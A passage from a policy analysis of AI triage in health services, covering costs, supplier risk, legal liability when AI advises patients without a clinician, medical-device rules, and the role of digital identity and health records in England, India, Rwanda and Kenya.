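Suppose AI handles a tenth of North East London's 876,000 patients a year. The model costs 10p a patient, half of the patients still need staff, and the service spends £2 million a year on software, safety checks and translation. Each patient then costs about £33: £0.10 for the model, £22.83 for the fixed costs and £10.50 for staff. That is more than the £21 a patient costs with staff alone. If a national service spent five times as much on fixed costs but handled a tenth of all answered 111 calls, the fixed cost would fall to £5.38 a patient and the total to about £16.

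The fixed costs here are illustrative, but they show why a national platform can make financial sense where a local one doesn't. The price of the model matters little. If it rose tenfold to £1, the national total would still be only about £17. The share of patients who come back to staff matters far more, because each ten percentage points adds £2.10. Even the £16 overstates the saving, since a service that handles fewer calls still needs its building and night staff.

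### When a supplier fails or a model disappears

A very low bid can be a warning that the supplier won't last. HealthHero also complained that London Ambulance Service's bid left little or no profit and appeared to lose money. The panel found that North East London's board had recorded no reasons for approving the bid's financial plan. An ambulance trust is a public body, so it is unlikely to close, but an AI company that sells below cost to win customers can run out of money, as Babylon did. Boards will need to examine such prices more carefully than North East London's appears to have done.

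111 contracts already deal with similar risks on the phone lines. South West London requires its provider to avoid single points of failure and, where possible, to use more than one phone carrier. It also requires arrangements for transferring records when the contract ends. An equivalent contract for AI would require a second model, already tested on the same difficult cases, and would let the health service take the triage rules and records to another supplier.

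A seven-year contract will also outlast several generations of AI models. If the supplier changes models once a year, somebody has to pay for at least six rounds of safety tests. Unless the contract requires the supplier to pay for them, the board may have to choose between paying an unplanned bill and keeping an old model that its maker is about to withdraw.

Buying from two suppliers gives less protection than it appears to if both use the same company's model. An outage of that model could stop the NHS App, the software in GP surgeries and the 111 phone line together, leaving all their patients to the remaining staff. Suppose AI had taken a tenth of 111 calls and the service had cut staff until they were again busy 95% of the time. During an outage, those staff would have about 6% more work than they could handle, and the queue would grow until the AI came back.

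## Who is liable when no clinician has seen the patient

It is harder for a health service to prepare for an AI model that gives someone the wrong advice than for one that stops working, because negligence law developed around professionals who make decisions and can explain them afterwards.

Suppose a 34-year-old man with a fever, aching muscles, fast breathing and cold hands opens a health service's app on a Friday evening. The app advises rest, fluids and paracetamol. On Sunday he dies of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that doctors can often treat if they start early. The level at which the service was running determines whom his family can hold responsible.

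### One death at three levels

The table shows how responsibility would probably fall in England.

| Who might answer for the death | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing clinician | Faces a negligence claim and a professional investigation | Nobody has this role | Nobody has this role |
| Provider | Answers for its staff and its own safety arrangements | Answers for how it chose, set up and monitored the AI | Also answers for how easily patients could reach a person |
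| The state | Pays claims through its indemnity schemes | Pays, and may have approved automatic advice | Pays, and has made automatic advice the normal route |
| Software maker | May have to repay the provider | May have to repay the provider, and can't point to a clinician's decision | As at Level 2, with many more patients exposed |

At Level 1, a nurse has read the AI's summary and approved the advice. A court would ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have done the same (the Bolam test) and whether their view stands up to logical analysis (a requirement from a later case, Bolitho). Both tests still apply when a clinician uses AI, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a commentary on a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*.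 A nurse who did not understand the tool, or did not properly check its output, would risk being found negligent. Her employer would be liable for any negligence, and her professional regulator could stop her practising.

At Level 2 there is no longer a nurse. Nobody can sue the AI, because it has no legal personality, and no regulator can strike it off. The provider still has a non-delegable duty, which means that it remains responsible for the patient's care whatever tools it uses. It also could not argue that, because the man never reached a clinician, it owed him nothing. In *Darnley v Croydon* (2018), the Supreme Court held a hospital trust liable after a receptionist gave a man with a head injury a misleading waiting time. A nurse would have seen him within half an hour, but he went home and suffered permanent brain damage.

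The family would therefore have someone to sue but might struggle to show what the provider did wrong. The mistake may have been a threshold set too high, a failure to test on patients with sepsis, or an unread warning from another practice. Any of these could have happened months before the man opened the app, and the provider and its supplier would hold the evidence.

William Mead, aged one, died of sepsis in England in December 2014 after contacts with GPs and a call to NHS 111, a Level 0 service. NHS England's review found several missed opportunities to save him, and that the call handlers' script was poor at detecting sepsis. Investigators could read the script and see which questions were missing. An LLM has no such script, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. NHS Resolution, the public body that handles negligence claims against the NHS, therefore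 advises providers to record which version of a tool was in use at any time.

### What the family would have to prove

As well as proving a mistake, the family must show that the man would probably have lived if the service had taken proper care. They can succeed if prompt treatment on Friday would have given him an 80% chance of survival. If his chance would have been only 45% even with prompt treatment, English law generally awards nothing for the death, because he would probably have died anyway. An AI that answers the same question differently on different days makes this harder to prove, since nobody can be sure what a properly run version would have told him.

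A claim is hardest to win when everyone behaved reasonably and the AI was still wrong. Clyde & Co expects a defendant to argue that the claim fails because a clinician who reasonably relied on the tool was not negligent. The firm also says a trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool. These positions are hard to reconcile at Level 2, where the tool's answer is the care the patient receives, and no court has yet had to choose between them.

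A patient could claim against the software maker under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. But Parliament wrote the Act with tangible goods in mind, and a chatbot may not count as a product. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors and so has a stake in who is held liable, warned that this gap leaves clinicians to take the blame for faulty AI, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*.

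The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposes to close this gap in its *Product liability* project. Software and AI would count as products, and where the evidence was exceptionally difficult, courts could presume a defect unless the maker disproved it. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate, so the law is unlikely to change before the NHS App's April 2028 deadline. European Union members have to bring software and AI under their product liability laws sooner, by December 2026, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*.

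### Why one clinician may be a weak safeguard

If the nurse at Level 1 approves 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, she has 90 seconds for each. If the AI wrongly tells one patient in 1,000 to stay at home, she meets a dangerous error about every third shift, among hundreds of summaries that look much the same. Over 220 shifts a year, she reviews 66,000 cases, 66 of them with dangerous errors. If she catches two-thirds of those errors, she still approves 22 under her own name.

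People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, which is known as automation bias. An extreme example of bulk sign-off comes from American health insurance. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's description of the process. Those doctors were deciding about payment rather than urgency, but the case shows that doctors may sign off decisions with very little review when an organisation values speed.

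A nurse working at that speed would take the blame for a system she barely controls. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppliers benefit from this arrangement because, if they sell a product as decision support, the clinician has officially made every decision, even when she had only 90 seconds to make it.

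Even so, in this example, removing the nurse would triple the number of dangerous errors that reach patients, from 22 to 66. A service should measure how many errors its reviewers catch before deciding whether to remove them. It could add invented cases with known errors to the queue, as airports do when they show X-ray screeners images of weapons. If reviewers caught only one in ten of these errors, Level 1 would offer little more protection than Level 2, and the service would need to slow the queue or find a better check.

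### Whether triage software counts as a medical device

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. *Appendix 1* of the MHRA's software guidance puts symptom checkers in Class I, the lowest-risk class, unless they "allow direct diagnosis", which puts them in Class IIa. The maker of a basic Class I device can itself declare that the device meets the rules, but an outside body has to assess a Class IIa device.

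Under the same guidance, software that only directs people to suitable care, such as a GP or an emergency department, is unlikely to be a device. An app that told the man "this looks like flu, so rest at home" might need outside assessment, while one that told him only to rest at home might not, although the advice would be just as dangerous. The agency's examples are not a ruling on any product, and the NHS App tool may well fall in the higher class, because its summaries help clinicians with diagnosis. But a supplier could reduce the regulation it faces by having the AI say less about what might be wrong.

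A guide from the NHS Innovation Service describes a much stricter scale, which puts software in Class III, the highest class, if it informs decisions that could lead to death. The European Union's rule is similar. In *Chapter 10 Software as a Medical Device*, the MHRA has also proposed matching scrutiny more closely to risk, so a triage tool that starts in Class I may not stay there.

NHS clinical safety standards also apply. DCB0129 covers the maker of a health IT system, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys it. The maker and the organisation must each list the ways the system could harm patients, explain how they have reduced those risks, and have a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, approve the case for using it. So even at Level 2, a clinician has approved the rules for all patients, though not the advice each one receives. It isn't clear how a professional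 regulator would judge that clinician if one patient in 100,000 died.

### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. According to the minutes of its second meeting, the commission agreed that uncertainty over liability was a "significant blocker" to adoption. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards.

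People chose whether to respond, so the 73% does not measure public opinion. The share ranged from 58% to 81% between groups, and patients were the most critical, according to MHRA's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* (2026). The groups differed less on liability, with 77% to 88% of each saying that the law was insufficient or had gaps. Some respondents wanted clinicians to be liable, while others wanted the provider or the manufacturer to be.

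The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Several bear directly on the sepsis case:

- Contracts between manufacturers and providers should set out who controls which risks, so that front-line staff don't carry all of them.
- The health department should bring health organisations together to make sure patients can get redress after poor care.
- Regulators should look harder at software whose makers have placed it in Class I themselves.
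- A new product could start in a few well-prepared organisations, with extra controls, while it gathers evidence for full authorisation.

Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares staged authorisation to the plates learner drivers put on their cars. This approach would suit a Level 2 trial limited to low-risk complaints.

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out next steps for each in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The MHRA also opened a new round of AI Airlock, its programme for testing AI products with their makers, to study how to monitor devices already in use, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). This is progress for a forecaster, but the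 man's family would not benefit yet, because the recommendation on redress is for organisations to work together and doesn't specify who pays.

### India's ban on AI that counsels patients

India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, issued on 25 March 2020, state that AI platforms are "not allowed to counsel the patients or prescribe any medicines to a patient". AI may support a registered doctor, but the doctor has to deliver the final advice or prescription. The guidelines describe counselling as specific advice to a patient, such as what to avoid eating, so telling a man with a fever to rest at home would very probably qualify. Telling him to go straight to hospital is easier to defend because it only directs him to care. An Indian service might therefore be able to lawfully automate urgent referrals but not the reassuring advice that would reduce doctors' workload.

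The National Medical Commission, which regulates doctors, issued new conduct rules in August 2023 but suspended them within three weeks, so the 2020 guidelines stayed in force. The national AI strategy of February 2026 is guidance and could not repeal them. The guidelines are weaker on enforcement. The regulator can blacklist a platform that breaks them, which stops doctors from using it. This would seriously threaten eSanjeevani, which depends on doctors, but would hardly affect a chatbot that operates without them.

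Consumer law gives patients of free public services little help. India's consumer commissions are meant to be quicker and cheaper than the courts, and the Supreme Court opened them to medical negligence claims in *Indian Medical Association v V.P. Shantha* (1995). But the court excluded hospitals that treat everyone free, and the Consumer Protection Act 2019 still excludes free services. The man's family could go to a commission if he had paid a private telemedicine company, but would probably need an ordinary court if he had used eSanjeevani.

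There they could sue the state for the negligence of its staff or claim that it had violated his right to life. In 1996 the Supreme Court awarded 25,000 rupees to Hakim Sheikh, a labourer whom several government hospitals in West Bengal had turned away after he fell from a train. A court could apply the same reasoning to software that wrongly keeps someone away from hospital. The small award suggests that the risk of paying compensation would not deter a state government much, so the ban on counselling is the bigger obstacle.

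### Rwanda, Kenya and South Africa

All three countries have data protection laws that limit decisions made entirely by machine. Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 gives people a right not to face such decisions if they are significantly affected, and Rwanda's 2021 privacy law has a similar rule. South Africa's rule is narrower and concerns automated profiling. Advising someone with sepsis to stay at home plainly affects them significantly. Kenya's law makes an exception if the person consents, so a Level 2 service could ask for consent before its first question. That consent would be less convincing at Level 3, where a sick person may have no other practical way to get care.

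England has similar limits. NHS Resolution tells providers to check whether an AI tool makes automated decisions under data protection law, and the rules are stricter for health data. Level 1 largely avoids the issue in all four countries, as long as the clinician's review is real.

Who could pay a claim varies more. In 2013 Rwanda passed a law requiring health professionals and facilities to carry liability insurance. An insurer asked to cover an AI's advice would want to know how often the advice is wrong, and could refuse or charge a high premium if nobody knew. If Babyl had used its AI without nurses, injured patients would have had to seek payment from an insurer after the company collapsed.

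In Kenya, county governments run most public clinics. A family can sue a county, but if the county doesn't pay, the law prevents the family from seizing public property. A family that wins may therefore get no money, and the county may face little pressure to make the software safer.

South Africa gives patients a clearer claim against the software maker than England does. Its Consumer Protection Act 2008 counts software as goods and makes producers liable for harm from unsafe goods, whether or not they were negligent. This liability applies even when the state is the buyer. Provincial health departments already pay large negligence claims out of the budgets that fund their hospitals. Both a province and its supplier would therefore have good reason to want a clinician in the process.

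### Where AI already acts without a clinician

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew certain prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Patients answer questions about their condition and medicines, and the system either renews the prescription or refers them to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled ones. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI acts alone.

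That safeguard is real but modest. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2% (a rough upper limit, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of cases). Utah accepted that uncertainty for renewals, which are much safer than triage because a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. The liability arrangement is easier to copy. The company took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions, so an injured patient has an insured defendant without having to find a doctor to blame.

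ADVOCATE, a more ambitious programme run by the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, aims to build AI that looks after people with heart disease around the clock, and to win approval for it from the Food and Drug Administration. A second AI would supervise the first. Unlike a human reviewer, it would not get tired, so it could check every conversation equally thoroughly. But two models trained on similar data may miss the same signs. If both missed the man's fast breathing, the second AI's check would only have created false confidence.

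Another English example is DERM, software made by Skin Analytics, which Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London uses to examine photographs of suspicious moles. It can clear some patients without a dermatologist's review. Like Utah's system, it handles one narrow decision after a clinician has seen the patient. No one has screened the people who open a general triage app, so they could have any problem. These precedents therefore make Level 2 more plausible for single issues, such as a repeat prescription, than for an unexplained fever.

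### Can the state simply absorb the risk?

The evidence that liability blocks adoption comes mainly from statements by commissioners, respondents and doctors' organisations, who all describe it as a problem. Participants at a March 2026 meeting of 18 organisations said that clinicians and the NHS may end up bearing most of the financial risk while other companies in the supply chain are shielded, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Research Engagement Report*. A GP partner who hears this may refuse to switch on automatic advice, regardless of how likely a claim is.

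But the NHS already insures itself. When someone sues a hospital trust, NHS Resolution takes over the case and pays the costs, and a separate state scheme covers GPs. NHS Resolution confirms in its guidance that these schemes cover negligence in care that uses AI, including in pilots. It also says AI should not replace clinical judgement "unless explicitly authorised otherwise", which leaves room for ministers or NHS England to authorise it. English law can largely handle AI harms without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a report on the legal statement. So a state that wanted Level 2 would not have to wait for a new insurance market.

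Extra claims could cost more than an AI service saves. In the earlier example, a national AI service that took a tenth of NHS 111's answered calls saved about £5 a patient, or £9.3 million a year. If each successful claim cost £500,000 with legal fees (an illustrative figure), 19 extra claims a year would cost more than that. One extra percentage point of under-triage would send about 3,300 more people a year to less urgent care than they needed, and the saving would be gone if one in 170 of them later won a claim.

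The cost of claims is also a poor guide to the harm. English law set the bereavement award at £15,120 in 2020, and only certain relatives can receive it. If the man had no dependants, his death would cost the state little, whereas a child who survived sepsis with brain damage could need more than £10 million for a lifetime of care. Claims also take years to arrive, while the savings appear in the first budget. A government that compared only the cost of claims with the savings could move to Level 2 too early.

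The state also cannot insure itself against public anger. In a December 2025 survey of 2,214 UK adults, described in the same report by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, triage and prioritisation were among the least acceptable uses of AI, and removing human oversight made every use less acceptable. If a patient dies at Level 1, a minister can say that a nurse reviewed the case, whereas at Level 2 the minister has to defend the decision not to have a nurse review it.

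Liability therefore seems more likely to hold services at Level 1 than to keep AI out. Adding AI while a clinician signs off each case changes little about who pays, and it protects the supplier, the provider and the minister by leaving the clinician responsible. Moving to Level 2 requires one of those three to accept the risk openly. In England, NHS England would probably have to issue a written authorisation naming the complaints the AI may handle alone, with confirmation that state indemnity applies. This could appear within months of a decision, long before Parliament changes product liability law. In India, the equivalent sign would be an amendment to the sentence on counselling.

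## What digital identity and health records make possible

An AI service allowed to advise patients without a clinician may still be unable to identify them. NHS 111 online asks for a patient's age, sex and postcode before it asks about symptoms, and asks for a name and phone number only if the patient chooses a referral, according to its *Privacy statement*. AI could also advise patients without identifying them. A digital identity, a verified electronic identifier that links a person to services and records, would let it do more for them, and their health records could make its advice safer. But many people with a digital health account rarely use it, and many of the oldest and poorest patients don't have one.

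### What each addition allows

A service can tell an anonymous caller to dial 999, rest at home or see a pharmacist, but it can't ring back if the line drops, recognise that the same person called yesterday or find out whether the advice was right.

A health service needs only an unverified name and phone number to ring someone back. NHS login, the account that patients use for the NHS App and other health services, has three levels of identity verification. With only an email address and a phone number, patients can book an appointment but not view it afterwards. If they also give details that match their NHS record, such as a date of birth, they can send their GP an online consultation. To read their records or manage appointments, they have to prove who they are, for example with a passport and a face scan.

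Even AI tools that book appointments can work without a login. Patients who open Rapid Health's booking tool in the NHS App can refuse to share their login details and type in their name instead, according to Manor Court Surgery's *NHS App Privacy Policy*. A verified identity saves typing and prevents mix-ups between patients. Verification matters more where the service must also check that an insurer will pay.

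A linked record adds medicines, allergies and past illnesses that patients forget or can't name. Linking triage decisions to later outcomes also creates an audit trail that can reveal missed cases. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022) linked NHS 111 calls from 40,261 adults with suspected Covid-19 to their GP, hospital and death records. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, they report that the calls led to urgent care for 74.2% of those who died or needed organ support within 30 days. The service advised the rest, roughly 300 people, to care for themselves or seek non-urgent care, though some of them probably got worse only after the call.

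The linked records also showed that the service was more likely to miss some patients, including people who had contacted 111 several times. The risk from diabetes may also have been underestimated. An anonymous service could not recognise a repeat caller, and would know about diabetes only if it asked.

NHS 111 online already links its answers to hospital records, but it anonymises the results before anyone analyses them. Analysts can therefore find a weakness in the questions but can't warn a patient who received the wrong advice. To warn patients, a service has to keep a way of contacting them and check on them within days.

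### A headache on blood thinners

Suppose a 74-year-old man has had a mild headache since he knocked his head on a cupboard yesterday. He takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. Blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely, even after a small knock, so he may need a scan.

Without his record, the AI has to find this out by asking. If it asks only whether he takes a blood thinner, he may say no, because he thinks of apixaban as his heart tablet. The AI could then advise paracetamol and rest. It would do better to name common blood thinners or ask him to read out the labels on his medicines. With his record, the AI would see apixaban before asking anything and could send him to hospital.

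Most of the benefit can come from asking patients about their medicines. If 500 of 10,000 people with headaches take blood thinners and good questions identify 80% of them, the AI still misses 100. If half of all patients prove their identity and the service can open a usable record for 80% of those, the records identify another 40, leaving 60. If everyone proved their identity, 20 would remain. These figures are illustrative and probably overstate the benefit of records, because older people are more likely to take blood thinners and less likely to use a login.

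Records can also be out of date. If the man stopped taking apixaban last month, an old entry could lead the AI to send him to hospital unnecessarily. If a hospital prescribed it last week, his GP's list may not include it yet. When a medicine is missing from the record, the AI should therefore ask about it instead of assuming that he doesn't take it.

### England has the accounts but not yet the single record

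The NHS App had 42.2 million registrations by the end of July 2026, but only 15.4 million people logged in that month, according to the NHS (2026). The registration total includes people who have since died, moved away or stopped using the app. The 28.3 million who logged in at least once over the previous year, about half of England's population, are a better guide to how many could reach an AI tool when they fall ill.

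Not every NHS login account gives access to a health record. In October 2023 there were 45.3 million accounts but 32.7 million verified identities (Horton, *NHS Login*, 2023). Since 29 September 2026, the service has been phasing in a check that lets people type in a passport number instead of photographing the passport (NHS login, *Releases 2026*, 2026). But the service deletes accounts with the two lower levels of identity proof after two years without use (NHS login, 2026), so someone who is rarely ill could find their account gone when they need it.

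The government's larger project is the Single Patient Record, which would bring together information from GPs, hospitals and social care. Its fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), sets out the timetable:

- By March 2027, clinicians should have better access to records for at least 80% of patients, through connections between existing regional systems.
- From 2028, all patients should be able to see a core set of their data in the NHS App.
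- By 2030, the full range of data should cover everyone in England.

The Health Bill has to pass first. It was at committee stage in the House of Lords in late October, when the Health Foundation, a think tank, called for further scrutiny and amendment in its *Briefing* (2026). On 1 December, the PoliticsHome opinion article *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) was still calling for the bill to include patient rights and open standards. GPs are worried about who will legally control the data, according to Lloyd (2026), a law firm partner, in *The Single Patient Record*.

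Delaying the bill wouldn't necessarily delay AI triage much, because GP records already hold most of the information triage needs. NHS App users view their GP records about 20 million times a month, according to Global Government Forum's *NHS App Roadmap highlights latest pilots, priorities and plans*. The AI system on trial in Sussex already uses patients' medical history. The man's apixaban would normally be in his GP record, unless a hospital had only just prescribed it.

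The expected gains from the single record are also modest. The government predicts up to 20,000 fewer emergency department visits a year, or about 55 a day across England (*20,000 fewer A&E visits a year thanks to single patient record*). Who may read the record matters more for AI. The bill leaves that to regulations, and the fact sheet mentions health professionals, support staff and patients. If the regulations let software read the record before any clinician is involved, that will be a clear sign that ministers are preparing for Level 2.

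### India has issued far more identifiers than it uses

India's health identifier is the Ayushman Bharat Health Account (ABHA), a 14-digit number. By 12 August 2026, the government had created 964.3 million ABHA numbers and linked more than 1.1 billion health records to them, an average of just over one record per number (Press Information Bureau, 2026). Linking is speeding up. The total doubled from 500 million to a billion in the 15 months to May, according to News On AIR's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission achieves milestone of over 100 crore health records* (2026).

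A linked record helps with triage only if someone can open it. Based on interviews and official data, *From Infrastructure to Impact* (Kommuru and Agarwal, 2026) describes the retrieval of records from another facility as "extremely low". It also warns that the number of accounts includes duplicates and about 130 million that the Covid vaccination platform created without separate explicit consent. Rajasthan's hospitals create an ABHA number automatically at the front desk, but fewer than 20% of the numbers there are linked to an electronic record. The government pays 20 rupees for each account created, whether or not anyone uses it later.

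Most people registered for ABHA in CSBC's *ABDM Citizen Diagnostic Survey* had mistaken it for the public health insurance card. Raghavendra (2025) reports in *India's Open Digital Health Ecosystem* seeing outpatients queue with handwritten prescriptions and paper booklets. The man with the headache might find a booklet he could read out over the phone more useful than his ABHA number.

Patients mainly use ABHA at the hospital entrance, where they scan a code and the system fills in their details and gives them a place in the queue. Nearly 400,000 people a day do this at 30,800 facilities, according to ANI's *India Hits 25 Cr OPD Registrations via ABHA Scan Service* (2026). That averages about 13 people per facility. A study cited in Press Information Bureau's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission* (2026) found that scanning cut waits from about an hour to between two and five minutes, but Kommuru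 and Agarwal heard that at busy hospitals the crowd had moved to the specialists' desks. An AI that asked about symptoms when patients scan would reach far more people than eSanjeevani's service for patients at home, and would need only the identifier.

### Rwanda and Kenya

In Rwanda's villages, more than 54,000 community health workers carry smartphones with an electronic record system, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The junior health minister, Yvan Butera, said in September that health centres can open the records these workers collect and that hospitals can monitor information from their areas. If AI advised a pregnant woman to go to hospital, staff there could in principle see her blood pressure readings from last month.

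Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools* was more cautious in July. The health organisation, which helped redesign the health centres' record system, eBuzima, wrote that about 70% of the country's roughly 500 centres used it and that a connection to the community workers' tools was still planned. The ministry may have connected the two since, or Butera may have been describing places where the connection already works. Even if he is right, about 150 centres may have no eBuzima record to open.

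The system also checks automatically whether the national health insurer will pay. Rwanda's national identity number makes such checks easier, but people get their identity card only at 16, so checks for a sick child depend on a parent's details. The government is building a new digital identity that will cover people from birth.

Kenya ties identity to insurance even more closely. The Social Health Authority replaced the old national insurance fund in October 2024, and adults normally register with their national identity number. Registration gives access to basic primary care, but hospital cover also requires contributions. Households without a formal employer must answer questions about their means and usually pay a year in advance. An AI could therefore correctly send a registered mother to hospital when she has no cover for the bill. If it could check her insurance, it could warn her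 or find a facility she can afford, but it should never make an emergency referral depend on the result.

### Who gets left out

Women hold 49.75% of ABHA accounts, according to IANS's *Ayushman Bharat surpasses 90 crore ABHA accounts, nearly half are women*. Access to phones is much less equal. In India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, only 54% of women had a mobile phone that they used themselves, and in rural areas fewer than half did. A woman with an account may still be unable to approve a request for her records because the notification goes to her husband's phone. The mobile industry body GSMA estimated that women in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa were around 30% less likely than men to use the internet on a phone in 2024.

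A shared phone also creates a privacy risk. If an AI service identifies people by phone number, it may mix up the records of a whole household. A follow-up text about a pregnancy or an HIV test could then reach someone the patient wanted to keep it from.

Age also limits who can use digital services in England. In early 2020, only 54% of people in the UK aged 75 or over had recently used the internet, according to the Office for National Statistics. The share has probably risen since, but this age group has more emergencies and takes more medicines than any other. If a fifth of patients can't use an app and they have two-fifths of the emergencies, even a perfect app would reach only 60% of emergencies, and its safety figures would exclude the rest. Giving relatives access would help, and NHS login was testing access to medical records for carers and others in late 2026.

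Some people also lack identity documents. About 8 million people in England and Wales had no passport at the 2021 census, so the new passport check will not help them. The NHS says they can use other photo identification or registration details from their GP surgery. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. The Press Information Bureau (2024) reported that India offers assisted and offline registration for ABHA where internet access is poor. This helps people get a number, but they may still need help every time they use it.

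Some people have identity documents but don't want to show them. Until 2018, the NHS gave patients' addresses to the Home Office to help it trace migrants. People who remember this may use an anonymous service but avoid one that requires a login.

### Consent, data abroad and the courts

Health records in India stay with the hospital or laboratory that created them, and other facilities need the patient's consent to see them. The patient has to find a notification in an app, check how long the access will last and approve it. Kommuru and Agarwal report that doctors in busy public hospitals often find it quicker to repeat a free test. *Pathology of Consent in India Digital Health Ecosystem* argues that such strict consent requirements can delay or even prevent care, but Chandrasekhar (2026) argues that some friction is needed to stop companies from treating health data as a commodity.

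Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different uses of patient data. A man with a possible brain bleed should not have to find a notification before a service can see his medicine list. The service could open the list at once, log who looked and tell him afterwards, but still ask for his explicit consent before a company used his conversation to train a model. The Single Patient Record bill makes a similar distinction, since it creates no new legal route for research or planning.

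Using an LLM can send data abroad even when the health record stays in the country, because the supplier may process the conversation elsewhere. Kenya's data protection law requires consent and safeguards before sensitive data leaves the country, and Rwanda's requires official authorisation to store personal data abroad. England's documents are not entirely clear, since NHS 111 online says it stores data on servers in England, while NHS Digital's *NHS111 online pathways dataset* allows transfers within Europe. A health service can avoid most of this problem by running a model on its own computers, but it has to pay for them.

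Courts have stopped identity and data projects at short notice. In October 2021, Kenya's High Court ruled that the rollout of a national digital identity card, Huduma Namba, was unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. In December 2025, the court suspended a health agreement under which the United States would provide up to $1.6 billion. A consumer group had argued that the agreement broke Kenya's data protection and digital health laws, according to Health Policy Watch's *Kenya’s High Court suspends US health deal*. The court at first blocked only the sharing of health data, but eight days later it suspended the whole agreement, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch*. As of January 2026, the suspension was due to last at least until a hearing on 12 February, according to JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026).

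In 2018 India's Supreme Court let the state require Aadhaar, the national biometric identity, for welfare benefits but struck down the provision that had let private companies demand it. Rulings like this one favour triage services that can still give advice after a court has cut off their access to identities or records, because an AI that requires a login would stop working altogether.

### Whether phone and voice services avoid the problem

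People can use a voice line without a smartphone, an app or the ability to read, and it can identify them without a login. NHS 111 Wales' *Using your information* says staff may ask for a caller's name, address, date of birth and GP, and an AI could ask the same questions. It may not need to ask where the caller is. NHS England's *NHS 111* says phone mast data typically locate a mobile to within 100 metres, which is precise enough to choose a local service.

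But a spoken name and date of birth don't prove who is calling, since a relative or former partner may know both. The AI could use the man's record to choose a more cautious disposition, but it should not read his medicines aloud to someone it has not verified. Speech recognition may also misspell a name, so that the AI finds no record or the wrong one. If a match is uncertain, it is safest to treat the caller as anonymous and ask about medicines.

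Voice services therefore avoid most of the exclusion caused by apps and documents, but they still exclude people who don't have their own phone. In villages where women share their husbands' phones, a community health worker with a smartphone may reach more women than a hotline can.

### Gate or accelerator

A gate is a condition a service must meet before AI can move up a level, whereas an accelerator only makes the move faster or more useful. At Level 0, identity is neither, because fixed-rule services already advise anonymous patients. At Level 1, verified identity is an accelerator, because a clinician needs some way to reply but unverified contact details are enough.

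Whether level 2 requires digital identity and health records depends on the decision. AI can tell an anonymous caller with crushing chest pain to dial 999, and the caller's record would add little. It must identify the patient for decisions that depend on medical history, such as renewing a prescription or ruling out a dangerous interaction between medicines. Advising someone with a headache to stay at home falls in between, because the AI can do it safely without a record only if its questions are good enough to find out whether the person takes a blood thinner.

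At Level 3, a compulsory login would be an obstacle, because a default route has to work for people who have no account, no papers or no phone of their own. An audit trail is closer to a real requirement at both Level 2 and Level 3, since without one a service can't show how many emergencies its AI misses. Safety depends on having one, but a government could still launch without it, so its absence wouldn't necessarily delay the launch. The number of identities a country has issued should therefore count for less in a forecast than whether its health service can trace patients after the AI has told them to stay at home.

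## Turning the evidence into dated forecasts

A dated forecast has to account for safety evidence, law, contracts and patient records, which all affect when AI can move up a level. In 2017, NHS England made a dated forecast about first contact, and there is now enough data to score it. Its main figure was nearly right, but most of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

### The forecast that a third of 111 would move online

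NHS England's *NHS111 Online Evaluation* (2017) predicted that 33% of NHS 111's activity would shift from the phone to an online service by 2020. The document, dated December 2017, had leaked to the press by 23 January 2018, the date of NHFT Libraries Daily Health News' *NHS 111 calls could be answered by ROBOTS within two years* (2018). The "robots" in the headline were fixed rules, so this was a forecast about Level 0, but it still tests how fast English patients change how they ask for help.

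The 33% figure came from Australia, where an online symptom checker had reached roughly that share in three years. NHS England's four pilots gave much weaker support. On average, about 6% of people had switched, and the pilots together had completed only 8,671 triages by the end of June 2017.

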